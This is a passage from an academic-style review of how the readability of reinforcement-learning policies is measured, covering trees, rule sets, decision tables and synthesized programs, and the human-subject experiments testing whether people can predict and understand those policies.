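In Virgolin and colleagues' equation, size is the number of variables, constants and operations. Adding a constant to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two items, one of which is an operation. Taking the sine of a variable lowers it by 4.1 points, and putting one such function inside another lowers it by a further 4.5. A byte count would miss most of this difference, since "sin" adds only a few characters. The equation explained about half of the variation in the scores, so it is only a rough guide. It also doesn't measure how much harder 22.592 is to handle than 2, because the only constants used were whole numbers up to 10 and multiples of π.

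Byte counts can even get worse when a program becomes easier to read. Writing "velocity" instead of "s[1]" makes the file larger, and so does adding comments. Unfolding all policies in the same style keeps this from distorting comparisons between them, but then the measure cannot reflect the benefit of good names.

Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits with loops and with sparsity, the extent to which a policy ignores its inputs. A loop that tells every unit in a game to attack the closest enemy takes two lines. If there are 50 units, unfolding the loop by writing out every operation in order would produce at least 50 lines, though a person would still need to understand the instruction only once. If the loop stays as it is, the program is short but its running time depends on the number of units. In a sparse policy for Seaquest, a weighted sum might have 175 weights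 of zero and only five that matter. Unless unfolding removes the zeros, the computer will multiply by all of them, whereas a reader would skip them.

Their times are also per decision, so a MountainCar policy that takes 200 steps to reach the top of the hill can get the same score as one that takes 100.

### Checking the measures against people

Kohler and colleagues compared their results with published findings and beliefs about which classes of model are easier to interpret, without asking anyone to read the policies. They concluded that the measures agreed with this earlier work. This provides some support for the measures, since one that rated large networks as more readable than small trees would be hard to trust.

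But this test is easy to pass. It requires ordering only a few broad classes, and many other quantities, such as the number of multiplications per decision, would also place trees ahead of networks. The two main measures also sometimes disagree. When a network takes up fewer bytes than a tree, only the running time supports the usual belief that trees are easier to read. Agreement about classes also provides no evidence about two policies of the same class, such as two trees that earn the same reward, and researchers often have to choose between policies like these.

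A better test would use policies on which the two measures disagree, such as a tree and a network for the same task, where the tree runs faster but the network has a smaller file. Researchers could ask people to predict each policy's actions and then describe each policy as a whole. If running time and file size capture Lipton's two kinds of simulatability, people should be better at predicting the tree's actions and at describing the network as a whole.

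In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had already tested a closely related measure on people. They rewrote trees, networks and logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) in pure Python, much as Kohler and colleagues later did, but they counted the operations instead of timing them. In one of their trees, an input that passed five tests took 17 operations and one that passed ten took 32. Each test adds three operations because the computer has to fetch a value, check whether it has reached a leaf, and choose a branch. A person looking at a diagram of the tree hardly has to think about whether they have reached a leaf.

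About a thousand people then worked out the models' outputs by hand. They took longer when a model used more operations, which supports using the amount of computation as a guide to reading time. Accuracy clearly fell as operations increased for the trees, but Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for logistic regression or networks, possibly because the operation counts within each type varied too little. The counts for those two types also did not overlap, so the experiment could not separate the effect of extra operations from the effect of model type.

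## Tests of people predicting what classification trees and rules will output

Much of what researchers know about how people read trees and rules comes from experiments with classifiers, which give one answer per input, such as whether an animal is a mammal or a reptile. Researchers who build readable policies draw on this work when they say people find trees easier to read than neural networks. Kohler and colleagues relied on that belief to check their measures of running time and file size.

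### The evidence that trees are easier than networks

Kohler and colleagues attribute the belief to user studies and cite four works. One is a 2014 article, which Freitas calls a position paper, on the strengths and weaknesses of five kinds of model. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) contrast Freitas's reliance on expert judgement with their own experiment on users. Another of the four, *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* by Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011), reviews ways to measure accuracy and comprehensibility and introduces a metric for how justifiable a model is, but its abstract mentions no experiment with users.

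Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, citing Freitas's position paper and Lipton's essay. Lipton reported no experiment and argued that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact network. Ringer and Tokic restrict their work to trees to maximize interpretability, so the mistaken citation supports a central choice in their method. They acknowledge that user studies are still needed to find out which measures match human understanding.

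Trees may still be easier for people to understand than networks. The experiment by Slack and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, and its results were consistent with this belief, but it tested only whether people could follow individual decisions. *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) criticizes research on measuring interpretability for mostly covering trees and rule lists and neglecting the models that people consider opaque. So when running time ranks trees ahead of networks, support for that ranking comes mostly from expert opinion and only slightly from experiments.

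### Tables, trees and rules

Researchers have more often compared readable formats with one another. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, tested decision tables, trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the answer for each. In the "single-hit" kind, every input matches exactly one row. A made-up table for a car might be:

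| Obstacle near? | Car fast? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brake |
| Yes | No | Coast |
| No | Either | Accelerate |

The participants were business students who had not used any of the formats before. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and they voted tables easiest to use. This experiment therefore supports tables more than trees. But a table that covers every combination of ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 rows unless some can be merged, so the advantage may not hold for policies with many inputs.

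Other comparisons rely on people's preferences. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1992 study in which users preferred trees to tables in games, and a 2004 study that found a preference for trees without oblique tests. The second result favours Marton and colleagues over Ding and colleagues on weighted sums, but it doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes with ordinary tests.

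In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, fifty students compared pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning methods. Later papers disagree about what the results show about model size. Piltaver and colleagues cite the study as evidence that trees are easier to understand than rules and that complexity makes models harder to understand. Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) also counts it as evidence for larger models, and offers a partial explanation. Most studies that favour small models test whether people can follow them, whereas Allahyari and Lavesson's results also reflect what the students already knew about the subject. A very short tree may be easy to follow but leave out features that a reader expects to matter.

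### The whole tree or the path to the answer

Piltaver and colleagues separated the size of a tree from the length of the path a reader has to follow. They used trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into seven classes by features such as whether they have feathers or lay eggs. There were 69 respondents, a mixture of students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists, and 52 of them completed the whole survey. They did four kinds of task:

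| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to fall into another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of a minority within a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

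Near-perfect scores on the first task did not guarantee good scores on the last, even though all the trees were small. Experience also mattered more on the harder tasks. Experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students 64%, but even students rarely made mistakes in classification. Readers could therefore score well on a forward-simulation test with small trees and still struggle to learn anything new from the trees.

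The researchers defined "question depth" as the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer a question. In the classification task, they compared questions of different depths, keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches per test constant. Deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents rated them significantly harder in 16. Depth had no effect on accuracy in this task, probably because the task was so easy. Adding leaves also slowed people down, but less consistently, and only when the question was not trivial.

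The length of the path therefore matters more than total size when a person follows one decision, which supports Kohler and colleagues' objection to node counts. The difference was smaller when respondents checked statements or looked for unusual properties, because these tasks required them to read more of the tree. The explanation task is weaker evidence about reading time because respondents had to click once for each level of depth, and the clicks took time.

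When respondents rated whole trees, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with average difficulty, while maximum depth had a correlation of only 0.57. When respondents directly compared two nine-leaf trees, one twice as deep as the other, they saw almost no difference in difficulty on average. Piltaver and colleagues also tried a measure that adds up the number of branches at each test on the way to a leaf, averaged over the animals in the data. For a tree with only yes-or-no tests, this is twice the expected path length. The measure's correlation with the ratings was 0.94. The ratings covered only 11 trees, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.97 is too small to show which measure is better.

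These results suggest that removing rarely used branches from a tree helps someone who wants to read the whole policy more than someone following a typical decision, because it hardly changes the expected path length. One of Ringer and Tokic's methods removes the nodes that the agent visits least, as long as the reward stays high enough. In a continuous version of the spacecraft-landing task, it reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average reward fell from 237 to 206. Even the smaller tree has almost three times as many leaves as the largest one that Piltaver and colleagues tested, and they warn against applying their results to much larger trees.

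Presentation mattered as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a drawn tree to the same tree in plain text by an average of 2.31, though familiarity may have increased this figure because they had used the drawn style throughout the survey. They preferred a 4-leaf tree to a 10-leaf one by 1.92, and meaningful feature names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Researchers usually print programmatic policies as text, and counting nodes or operations would not show the difference between a drawn tree and the same tree in text.

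People also took longer and made more mistakes when they checked a statement that contained a "not", and negation had a larger effect than extra depth or extra leaves. A policy that brakes "if the road is not clear" may therefore be harder to check than one that brakes "if the road is blocked", even though each condition counts as one test.

### What slows people down in a set of rules

Lage and colleagues studied rule sets, in which each line gives a condition and the answer that follows from it. They wrote the rules themselves so that they could change one property at a time. The rules recommended food for aliens in one version and medicine for aliens in the other, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

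In the three tasks, participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether the recommendation was correct. The researchers recruited 900 people online but kept only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules, and may underestimate how often an ordinary reader would make mistakes.

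The rules had between 2 and 10 lines, and some used intermediate concepts. For example, a rule set could define "restless" as "nodding or grumpy" and use the word in later lines, or it could write out "nodding or grumpy" each time. The estimated effects on the time taken for a correct answer were:

| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each line's answer | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
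| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more appearance of each input condition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

The effects of new concepts were statistically clear in both versions. The effects of extra lines and terms were clear in only one version after the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests, and the effect of repetition was clear in neither. One new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines, so a line count would miss most of this delay. Repetition seemed to matter little, which suggests that a node count may exaggerate the difficulty of a tree that repeats the same tests in several branches.

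The slowdown from named concepts is surprising, since programmers usually name a piece of logic to make code easier to read. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Names also had little chance to help in this experiment, because each question was about a different alien and participants had to look up definitions they would not use again. An engineer who works with the same policy for months needs to learn a name only once. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and others in which concepts that people recognized sometimes made them faster.

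None of the changes to the rules had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the effects showed up in response time instead because they had asked participants to put accuracy before speed. The kind of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on rule length, when people had to consider a change to the input instead of predicting an output, their odds of answering correctly were about a quarter as high in the medicine version and a fifth as high in the food version. Participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times, but they earned more per hour if they finished quickly, so they had a reason to dislike slow questions.

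Undergraduates surveyed for *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) took less than half as long to understand and use the paper's own rule-based model as they did with rule-based models from two older methods. The models differed in both size and format, so the survey cannot show which of these caused the difference in time.

Some researchers have built reading time into the training process. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) asks people to predict a model's output and gives the model this score for each input:

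score = longest time allowed − average time people took

The score is zero if people take longer than the limit. With a limit of 60 seconds and an average time of 18 seconds, the score would be 42. The method averages the scores over the inputs, so common inputs count for more, as they do in expected path length. The formula uses only time, so a model that people misread quickly could get a high score. This would matter little in Piltaver and colleagues' classification task, where almost everyone answered correctly, but would be a serious problem in their task of finding unusual properties.

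### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

An engineer may read a policy to find out where it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people find its mistakes. Their four experiments had 3,800 participants in total. Each model estimated the price of a New York apartment as a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the features and the estimates.

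In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments with the model's estimates and the real prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and gave their own estimate of the price. For the ten ordinary apartments among these twelve, all versions of the model gave the same rounded estimate, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

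People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw only the examples. A second experiment with 750 new participants produced the same pattern. A forward-simulation test therefore needs a comparison group that has seen the model's behaviour but not its workings. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether a good score comes from reading the model or from watching it, and they could miss cases where reading the model makes people's predictions worse.

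The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this estimate than people who could not, even though the weights showed why it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the strange layout. In a later experiment, they added a message pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

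People's confidence in a model was a poor guide to how closely they followed its estimates. In the first experiment, people were 0.25 points more confident, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they followed its estimates no more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

These experiments used weighted sums, so they are most relevant to linear policies and oblique trees. A tree might leave readers more attention for the case itself, since they can ignore branches that don't apply. But the results are a reason not to assume that people who can predict a policy's actions will also notice when those actions are bad.

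### From one answer to a whole episode

Control policies usually take numbers such as angles and velocities as input. All but one of the features in Piltaver and colleagues' animal data were yes-or-no properties, and the researchers say their results need confirmation in fields where numbers matter more. Their respondents were also familiar with properties such as having feathers, whereas someone who reads "pole velocity at most −0.800" may follow the test correctly without knowing what such a velocity looks like.

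A policy also makes many decisions in a row. A person as fast and accurate as the participants in Piltaver and colleagues' classification task would need about an hour to work through a 200-step episode of MountainCar, and would make about five mistakes. This is a rough estimate. Consecutive states are often so similar that a reader could see at a glance that the same leaf still applies, which would save a lot of time.

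The estimate also assumes that the reader sees the true state before every decision. Someone who knows only the starting state has to work out where the car goes after each push. If they get one push wrong, the imagined car no longer matches the real one, and they may then apply the policy correctly to the wrong states. But a policy that keeps a pole upright by correcting every lean may soon bring the imagined pole back close to the real one. Whether a mistake matters therefore depends on the task as well as on how easy the policy is to read. A classification experiment can't measure this, because a wrong answer about one animal has no effect on the next.

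A policy's actions also affect which inputs it will receive. Lipton describes a medical model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. They died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would receive less treatment and the prediction would no longer be true. A person could predict every output of such a rule, but would have to know how the hospital treats its patients to see the danger.

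Researchers who test people on control policies have to choose the states carefully. Kohler and colleagues found that simple policies performed worse when they learned only from states the original network visited than when they also learned from states they reached themselves. Similarly, if all the questions in a test for people come from successful episodes, the test will show whether people can predict the policy when things are going well, but not what they expect it to do after a mistake.

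## Tests of people predicting what a control policy will do

The simplest way to test people on a control policy is to treat it like a classifier: give them a state and ask which action the policy will take. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Killian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to train decision trees by gradient descent, the gradual weight adjustment normally used for neural networks. A 2020 version by Silva and others added an experiment in which 15 people predicted a policy's actions from given states in CartPole.

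The participants worked with a tree, a decision list and a small neural network. A decision list is a chain of tests that each either give an action or pass the state to the next test. For each policy, people worked out the action in five states and rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. They rated the tree and the list as easier to understand than the network, and worked out the actions faster with both. The researchers did not report how often people named the right action, so the experiment does not show whether the faster answers were also more accurate.

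Accuracy figures from only five questions would need careful reading. CartPole has two actions, so a person who guesses is right half the time on average. About one guesser in five would predict the action correctly in at least four of the five states, and one in 32 would be right in all five.

### A network with about ten numbers

The network in this experiment was unusually simple. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues had found that a network with no hidden layers did best at CartPole. It also had no activation functions, the operations (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) that let a network do more than add up weighted inputs. With four inputs and two actions, it had about ten adjustable numbers, compared with about 4,600 in the network Vos and Verwer trained. It is a linear policy, which for two actions is equivalent to a single test in an oblique tree.

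The researchers considered even this network's diagram too complicated for the study, so they gave participants a simplified "one-hot" version with binarized weights, which can each take only two values.

The simplification strengthens the result in one respect, because people who were slow with this network would be far slower at tracing one with thousands of weights. But the experiment is better evidence of how trees compare with weighted sums than of how they compare with neural networks in general, and a weighted sum might have done better written as a short rule with round numbers than drawn as a network diagram. The experiment also can't show whether people could learn to predict a large network another way, such as by watching it act.

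Before pruning, the CartPole tree also had two tests that led to the same action whatever the result. Someone could trace the tree correctly for every state without noticing that these tests were useless.

### Four versions of one driving policy

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested 231 people online with a simulated car on a three-lane highway. They wrote the same policy in four formats, and each participant saw only one:

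- **Tree:** a diagram of the decision tree.
- **Basic text:** a paragraph that a template generated from the tree.
- **Simplified text:** the same description in plainer language, with indentation.
- **Program:** a set of if-else statements in pseudocode.

The policy was a complete tree of depth three, with seven tests and eight leaves. All four versions contained the same logic, so any difference in people's predictions had to come from the presentation.

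This policy came from a collection of 200 driving policies that people had specified in earlier research on turning plain-language instructions into trees, including *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021). The tests in its tree therefore probably reflect how a person thinks about driving. An algorithm that searches for reward doesn't choose tests based on whether they make sense to a driver, so a synthesized tree of the same size could be harder to use.

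Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, which they could replay at any time. They then saw four eight-second clips. After each, they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated their confidence. Finally, they answered the same questions with the policy in front of them.

Tambwekar and Gombolay counted correct answers and also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

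score = Σ c(after) × δ(after) − Σ c(before) × δ(before)

Each sum covers the four clips. The value of δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c runs from 0.2 for "not confident" to 1 for "extremely confident". Here is a made-up participant:

| Clip | Before seeing the policy | After seeing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, confidence 0.6: +0.6 | Right, confidence 1.0: +1.0 |
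| 2 | Wrong, confidence 0.8: −0.8 | Right, confidence 0.6: +0.6 |
| 3 | Wrong, confidence 0.4: −0.4 | Wrong, confidence 0.2: −0.2 |
| 4 | Right, confidence 0.4: +0.4 | Right, confidence 0.8: +0.8 |
| Total | −0.2 | +2.2 |

The score is 2.2 − (−0.2) = 2.4, on a scale from −8 to 8. Only the answer to the second clip changed, which contributed 1.4 points. The other 1.0 came from shifts in confidence. People score higher when they are sure of their right answers and unsure of their wrong ones, and it is useful to know whether someone who supervises a car has this ability. But a person can score high without learning to make many more correct predictions, so the number of correct predictions is also needed.

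The significant differences were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers after seeing the policy (out of 4) | Tree ahead of simplified text by 1.26 and of basic text by 1.14 |
| Confidence-weighted score | Tree ahead of simplified text by 2.52, program ahead of simplified text by 1.41 |
| Rated usefulness | Simplified text ahead of tree and program |
| Rated ease of use | Program behind the other three |
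| Intention to use | Simplified text ahead of program |
| Trust | No significant difference between formats |

An extra 1.26 correct answers out of four is a large effect, about 31 percentage points. It is adjusted for how many questions people answered correctly before they saw the policy.

Tambwekar and Gombolay did not report a direct comparison of the tree and the program. The tree's lead over simplified text was 1.10 points larger than the program's, and each lead had a standard error of about 0.56. If the groups were of similar size, the difference between tree and program would have roughly the same standard error, so it would be at the usual threshold for statistical significance. People may therefore predict better from a diagram than from the same logic in code, but a new experiment would have to confirm this.

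### Why ratings cannot replace predictions

People rated simplified text as more useful than the tree, but they predicted the car's behaviour less accurately with the text. One of the statements used to measure usefulness was that the agent "will improve my performance", so agreement with that statement was a poor guide to how well people did on the prediction task.

Each participant saw and rated only one format, so nobody directly chose text over a tree. The tree also did about as well as the two texts on ease of use, and only the program did worse. The difference in usefulness may arise because a paragraph reads smoothly from start to finish, while predicting an action requires finding the one branch that applies, which is easier in a diagram.

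Some participants' comments matched the results for the format they used. One person said the tree had helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision, and the policy did depend mainly on the closest car. One reader of the program said it had made them second-guess their first answer, and another called it "functionally useless" for the task.

Computing experience affected both predictions and ratings. Among people with little computing experience, the tree's advantage over simplified text in prediction score was 2.16 points smaller, and the program's advantage was 1.44 points smaller. Tambwekar and Gombolay's wording could also mean that these people did better with text than with the tree, but this seems unlikely. Only 46 participants reported any computing experience, and the tree could hardly have come out so far ahead overall if the other 185 had done much worse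 with it. When rating usefulness, people with more experience also favored text over the program by less. Testing only programmers may therefore overstate how readable code is for other users.

The introductory video showed the car reaching a finish line to some people and crashing to others, although the same policy drove it both times. People who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude towards the agent, but their prediction scores and their ratings of usefulness and ease of use did not differ significantly. The effect on trust was unclear because the data did not meet the assumptions of the main statistical test. Tambwekar and Gombolay mention a similar study by Vered and others in which people who had seen a failure made less accurate decisions, so seeing a crash may have more effect in other tasks.

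Choosing explanations by preference alone can also make people more likely to follow advice inappropriately. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe a 2024 study by Silva and others on explanations that adapt to each user. People inappropriately followed the system's advice less often when it balanced their preferences against their performance than when it considered preferences alone.

Researchers could give people a better basis for rating explanations by first telling them how accurately they answered the test questions. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people used summaries to answer questions about how several agents coordinate their tasks, and learned how accurate they had been before rating the summaries. People who have just seen their mistakes are less likely to confuse a pleasant explanation with a useful one. But their ratings then depend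 partly on the test results, so they are no longer independent evidence.

### Explaining one decision in words

An explanation in language sometimes does at least as well as a tree. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first distilled an agent's policy into a tree. For each state, it took the path through the tree that led to the action and asked a language model to explain the action using the tests on that path.

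The agents worked in a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. An engineer might explore every room before clearing anything, or clear rubble as soon as it appears. The same move can fit either strategy. The 29 participants watched a recording without knowing the strategy, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation, and predicted again. There were four kinds of explanation:

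- the language model's account based on the tree path
- the language model's account based on examples of the agent's states and actions
- a template that put the tests on the path into words
- an account by a human expert

People predicted significantly better with the path-based account than with the example-based one, the template or no explanation. The size of each advantage is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report odds ratios of about 4, 14 and 18 but match them to different comparisons in the main text and the appendix. An odds ratio of 4 would raise accuracy from 40% to about 73%, and a ratio of 14 would raise it to about 90%.

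The path-based accounts and the expert's did not differ significantly in how often they led to correct predictions. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because there were only 16 pairs of answers in which just one account led to a correct prediction.

Participants' preferences again did not match their accuracy. They predicted much better with the path-based explanations than with the example-based ones, but did not prefer them. They preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones, but were not clearly more accurate with them. In interviews, some said that an example-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but that they liked it as much or more because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also did not reliably spot the language model's false statements, and the passages they marked as wrong had no significant relationship with the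 actual errors.

The template was the closest of the four to reading the policy itself, but the language model's rewording of the same path helped people more. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, people did worse with text than with a tree, but those texts described the whole policy, so the reader had to find the right branch. Zhang and colleagues had already selected the branch, and the language model's rewording could include a guess about the agent's goal. If a path checks only for unexplored rooms, for example, the agent is probably exploring. That guess helps people predict the agent's next move, which a list of tests for the current move doesn't explain.

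The explanation still describes a distilled tree and not the agent itself, so it can be wrong wherever the two differ.

### Guessing, practice and what people already know

A prediction score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment, each question had five options, so a person guessing at random would get 0.8 out of 4 on average. People could probably do better than that without seeing the policy, since their knowledge of driving lets them rule out some options. Their answers before they saw the policy are therefore a better baseline.

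A baseline calculated from the number of available actions can be even more misleading. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) showed people selected states from Atari games together with a readable policy distilled from a network, and asked them which action it would take. One of the games in the paper, Ms. Pac-Man, has nine actions, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. But one of the three networks trained on this game took the same action throughout its recorded episodes, so anyone who noticed this could predict it perfectly without reading the policy. A fairer baseline is the score from always naming the policy's most common action. This is close to 50% in CartPole, where a good policy pushes left and right about equally often, but it can be much higher for a car on an open road, which may hold its speed most of the time.

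The trees that Qian and colleagues distilled take as input 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. A person given these numbers could follow the tree's tests, but the numbers need not correspond to anything a player would recognize, such as the distance to a ghost. In that case, a person could score high just by comparing numbers, and might still have no idea what the agent will do when they watch the game.

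Asking the same questions before and after people see a policy accounts for what they already knew, but it does not separate the effect of the policy from the effect of practice. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants saw the same four clips twice, and some may have improved because they looked again. Every group had the same practice, so the formats can still be compared with each other, but it is hard to say how much any format helped compared with none. Zhang and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because the prediction without an explanation always came first. A control group that answered twice without reading the policy would solve the problem in both experiments.

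Prior knowledge is especially important when the policy behaves as people expect. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose highway driving partly because most people have an idea of how a car should behave, so they could test whether an explanation could change it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) instead limited what people could guess from prior knowledge. Its experiment taught people the policies of two robots and asked them to predict the robots' actions in new environments. One robot, a taxi, loses reward for driving through mud and gains it at recharge stations, but participants saw yellow squares and green hexagons instead, so they could not guess from the pictures that the taxi would avoid mud.

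Disguising the task gives a cleaner measure of what people learn about a policy, but it also keeps them from using background knowledge, as real users would. An engineer who reads "turn if there is mud ahead" can use what they know about mud to check the rule and remember it, and Piltaver and colleagues' respondents strongly preferred meaningful names. A disguised test may therefore underestimate how well people would read the policy in practice. If the task is not disguised, people's scores may partly reflect what they already knew.

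The choice of states also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues tested language models on moments when the engineer's move was consistent with both exploring and clearing rubble. Without the tree path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was clearing rubble and rescuing victims. Most of its explanations were right when the agent was doing this, but almost none were right when the agent was exploring. A test with only rubble-clearing agents would have made the model appear to understand the behaviour. People also make assumptions, so the most informative questions are about states in which the policy's action differs from the one a reader would probably guess.

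### One step or a sequence

The CartPole participants had the exact numbers for each state and only had to name one action. Tambwekar and Gombolay asked for a set of actions because this requires several predictions in one answer. A person also has to imagine how the traffic will change between actions. For example, one option was that the car would keep its speed and crash into the car ahead.

Predicting a sequence of decisions is closer to what a supervisor of a self-driving car has to do than predicting a single one, but mistakes are harder to interpret. A person who reads each decision correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get a sequence of five entirely right only 59% of the time, even if they always knew what the traffic would do. A lower score could mean that they mispredicted the traffic. Researchers could separate mistakes about the policy from mistakes about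 the traffic by asking one group to predict the whole sequence from the start and showing another group the true state after each action before they predict the next. The second group's mistakes would come mainly from misreading the policy, and the difference between the groups would show how much of the difficulty comes from predicting the traffic.

An explanation of one decision may also be little help in predicting the next. When GPT-4 predicted the rescuing agents' next moves from its own path-based explanations, it was right 80% of the time if the agent was still on its way to a goal, but only 40% if the agent was about to reach it. The path explained why the agent was finishing its current job but contained little about what it would do afterwards. A person who reads only the active branch of a tree would have the same problem, but could look up the next branch if they had the whole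 tree.

Correct predictions can also come from the wrong idea of a policy. One of Zhang and colleagues' agents followed a fixed route and ignored both victims and rubble. From examples of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 predicted well over half of its next moves by noticing that it moved north and south, but never identified why it moved that way. A person could do the same after watching a short video. Their predictions would be right until the route changed direction, so a test should include moments when an obvious pattern breaks, or ask people to explain their answers.

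## When a synthesized program is no easier to inspect than a neural network

People had specified the highway policy that Tambwekar and Gombolay tested. Bashir and colleagues instead tested people on programs that search algorithms had written.

In one study, 33 people read five programs for Karel the Robot. In another, 60 people read four programs for the strategy game MicroRTS. Two of those four came directly from a search algorithm, and the other two were the same programs with useless code added, which roughly doubled their length.

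The researchers recruited participants through the mailing lists of two computing science departments. Participants rated their own programming experience from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), averaging 2.68 in the Karel study and 1.78 in the MicroRTS study. They read a tutorial on the game and its language and answered review questions. They then rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5 and chose which of several videos best matched the program's behaviour.

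| Program | Task | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | Reach a marker on a staircase | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | Reach a marker in a maze | 4.03 | 69% |
| FourCorners | Put a marker in each corner | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | Put a marker in every cell | 2.53 | 66% |
| TopOff | Add a marker to each one in the bottom row | 3.09 | 31% |
| MicroRTS 1 | Win the game | 3.90 | 56% |
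| MicroRTS 2 | Win the game | 3.90 | 59% |
| MicroRTS 1 with useless code | Win the game | 3.40 | 49% |
| MicroRTS 2 with useless code | Win the game | 3.19 | 40% |

The averages correspond to 32 sets of answers for Karel and 63 for MicroRTS. These counts differ slightly from the stated numbers of participants, but the difference hardly affects the results.

All five Karel programs use the same small language, but their ratings range from 2.53 to 4.25. This supports the researchers' view that the language alone is not enough to make a policy readable.

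The video results are harder to interpret because Bashir and colleagues do not state how many videos each question offered. Guessing would be right half the time with two videos and a quarter of the time with four. With the margin of error, the TopOff score ranges from about 18% to 45%. That range includes the score expected from guessing among three, four or five videos, and it is below the score expected from guessing between two. So there is no sign that people as a group understood TopOff. Seeder's range, 52% to 80%, is above chance however many videos there were.

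No one in either study inspected a neural network for the same task. The results therefore show how much synthesized programs differ from one another, but only argument supports the claim that some are as hard to inspect as a network.

### Why ratings and answers disagree

Maze got a much higher rating than Seeder, but people chose the right video about equally often for both. Seeder and TopOff had ratings too close to separate statistically, but Seeder had twice as many right answers.

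Some participants said they could easily rule out some of the videos for Seeder. Bashir and colleagues suspect that this raised Seeder's score, since plausible wrong answers are hard to design. Seeder's program repeatedly puts down markers, so anyone who notices this can reject a video in which most of the grid stays empty, even without knowing how Karel gets from one cell to the next.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. Participants always rated a program before they saw its videos, so a rating reflects how clear the program looked before they could test their understanding. Bashir and colleagues do not report whether people who rated a program highly were also more likely to choose the right video for it.

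### Tracing Seeder by hand

Seeder comes from *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024). The search behind it starts with a random program, compares 250 random variations, keeps the best one, and repeats this until no variation earns more reward. In plain notation, the result is:

```
turn left
while there is no marker here:
    put down a marker
    repeat 10 times: move
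    repeat 5 times:
        while there is a marker here:
            turn left
            move
            turn right
        pick up a marker
while the way ahead is clear:
    turn left
```

Each of these instructions is easy to follow on its own, but it is much harder to see why together they fill a grid with markers, the task for which the program earned the maximum reward.

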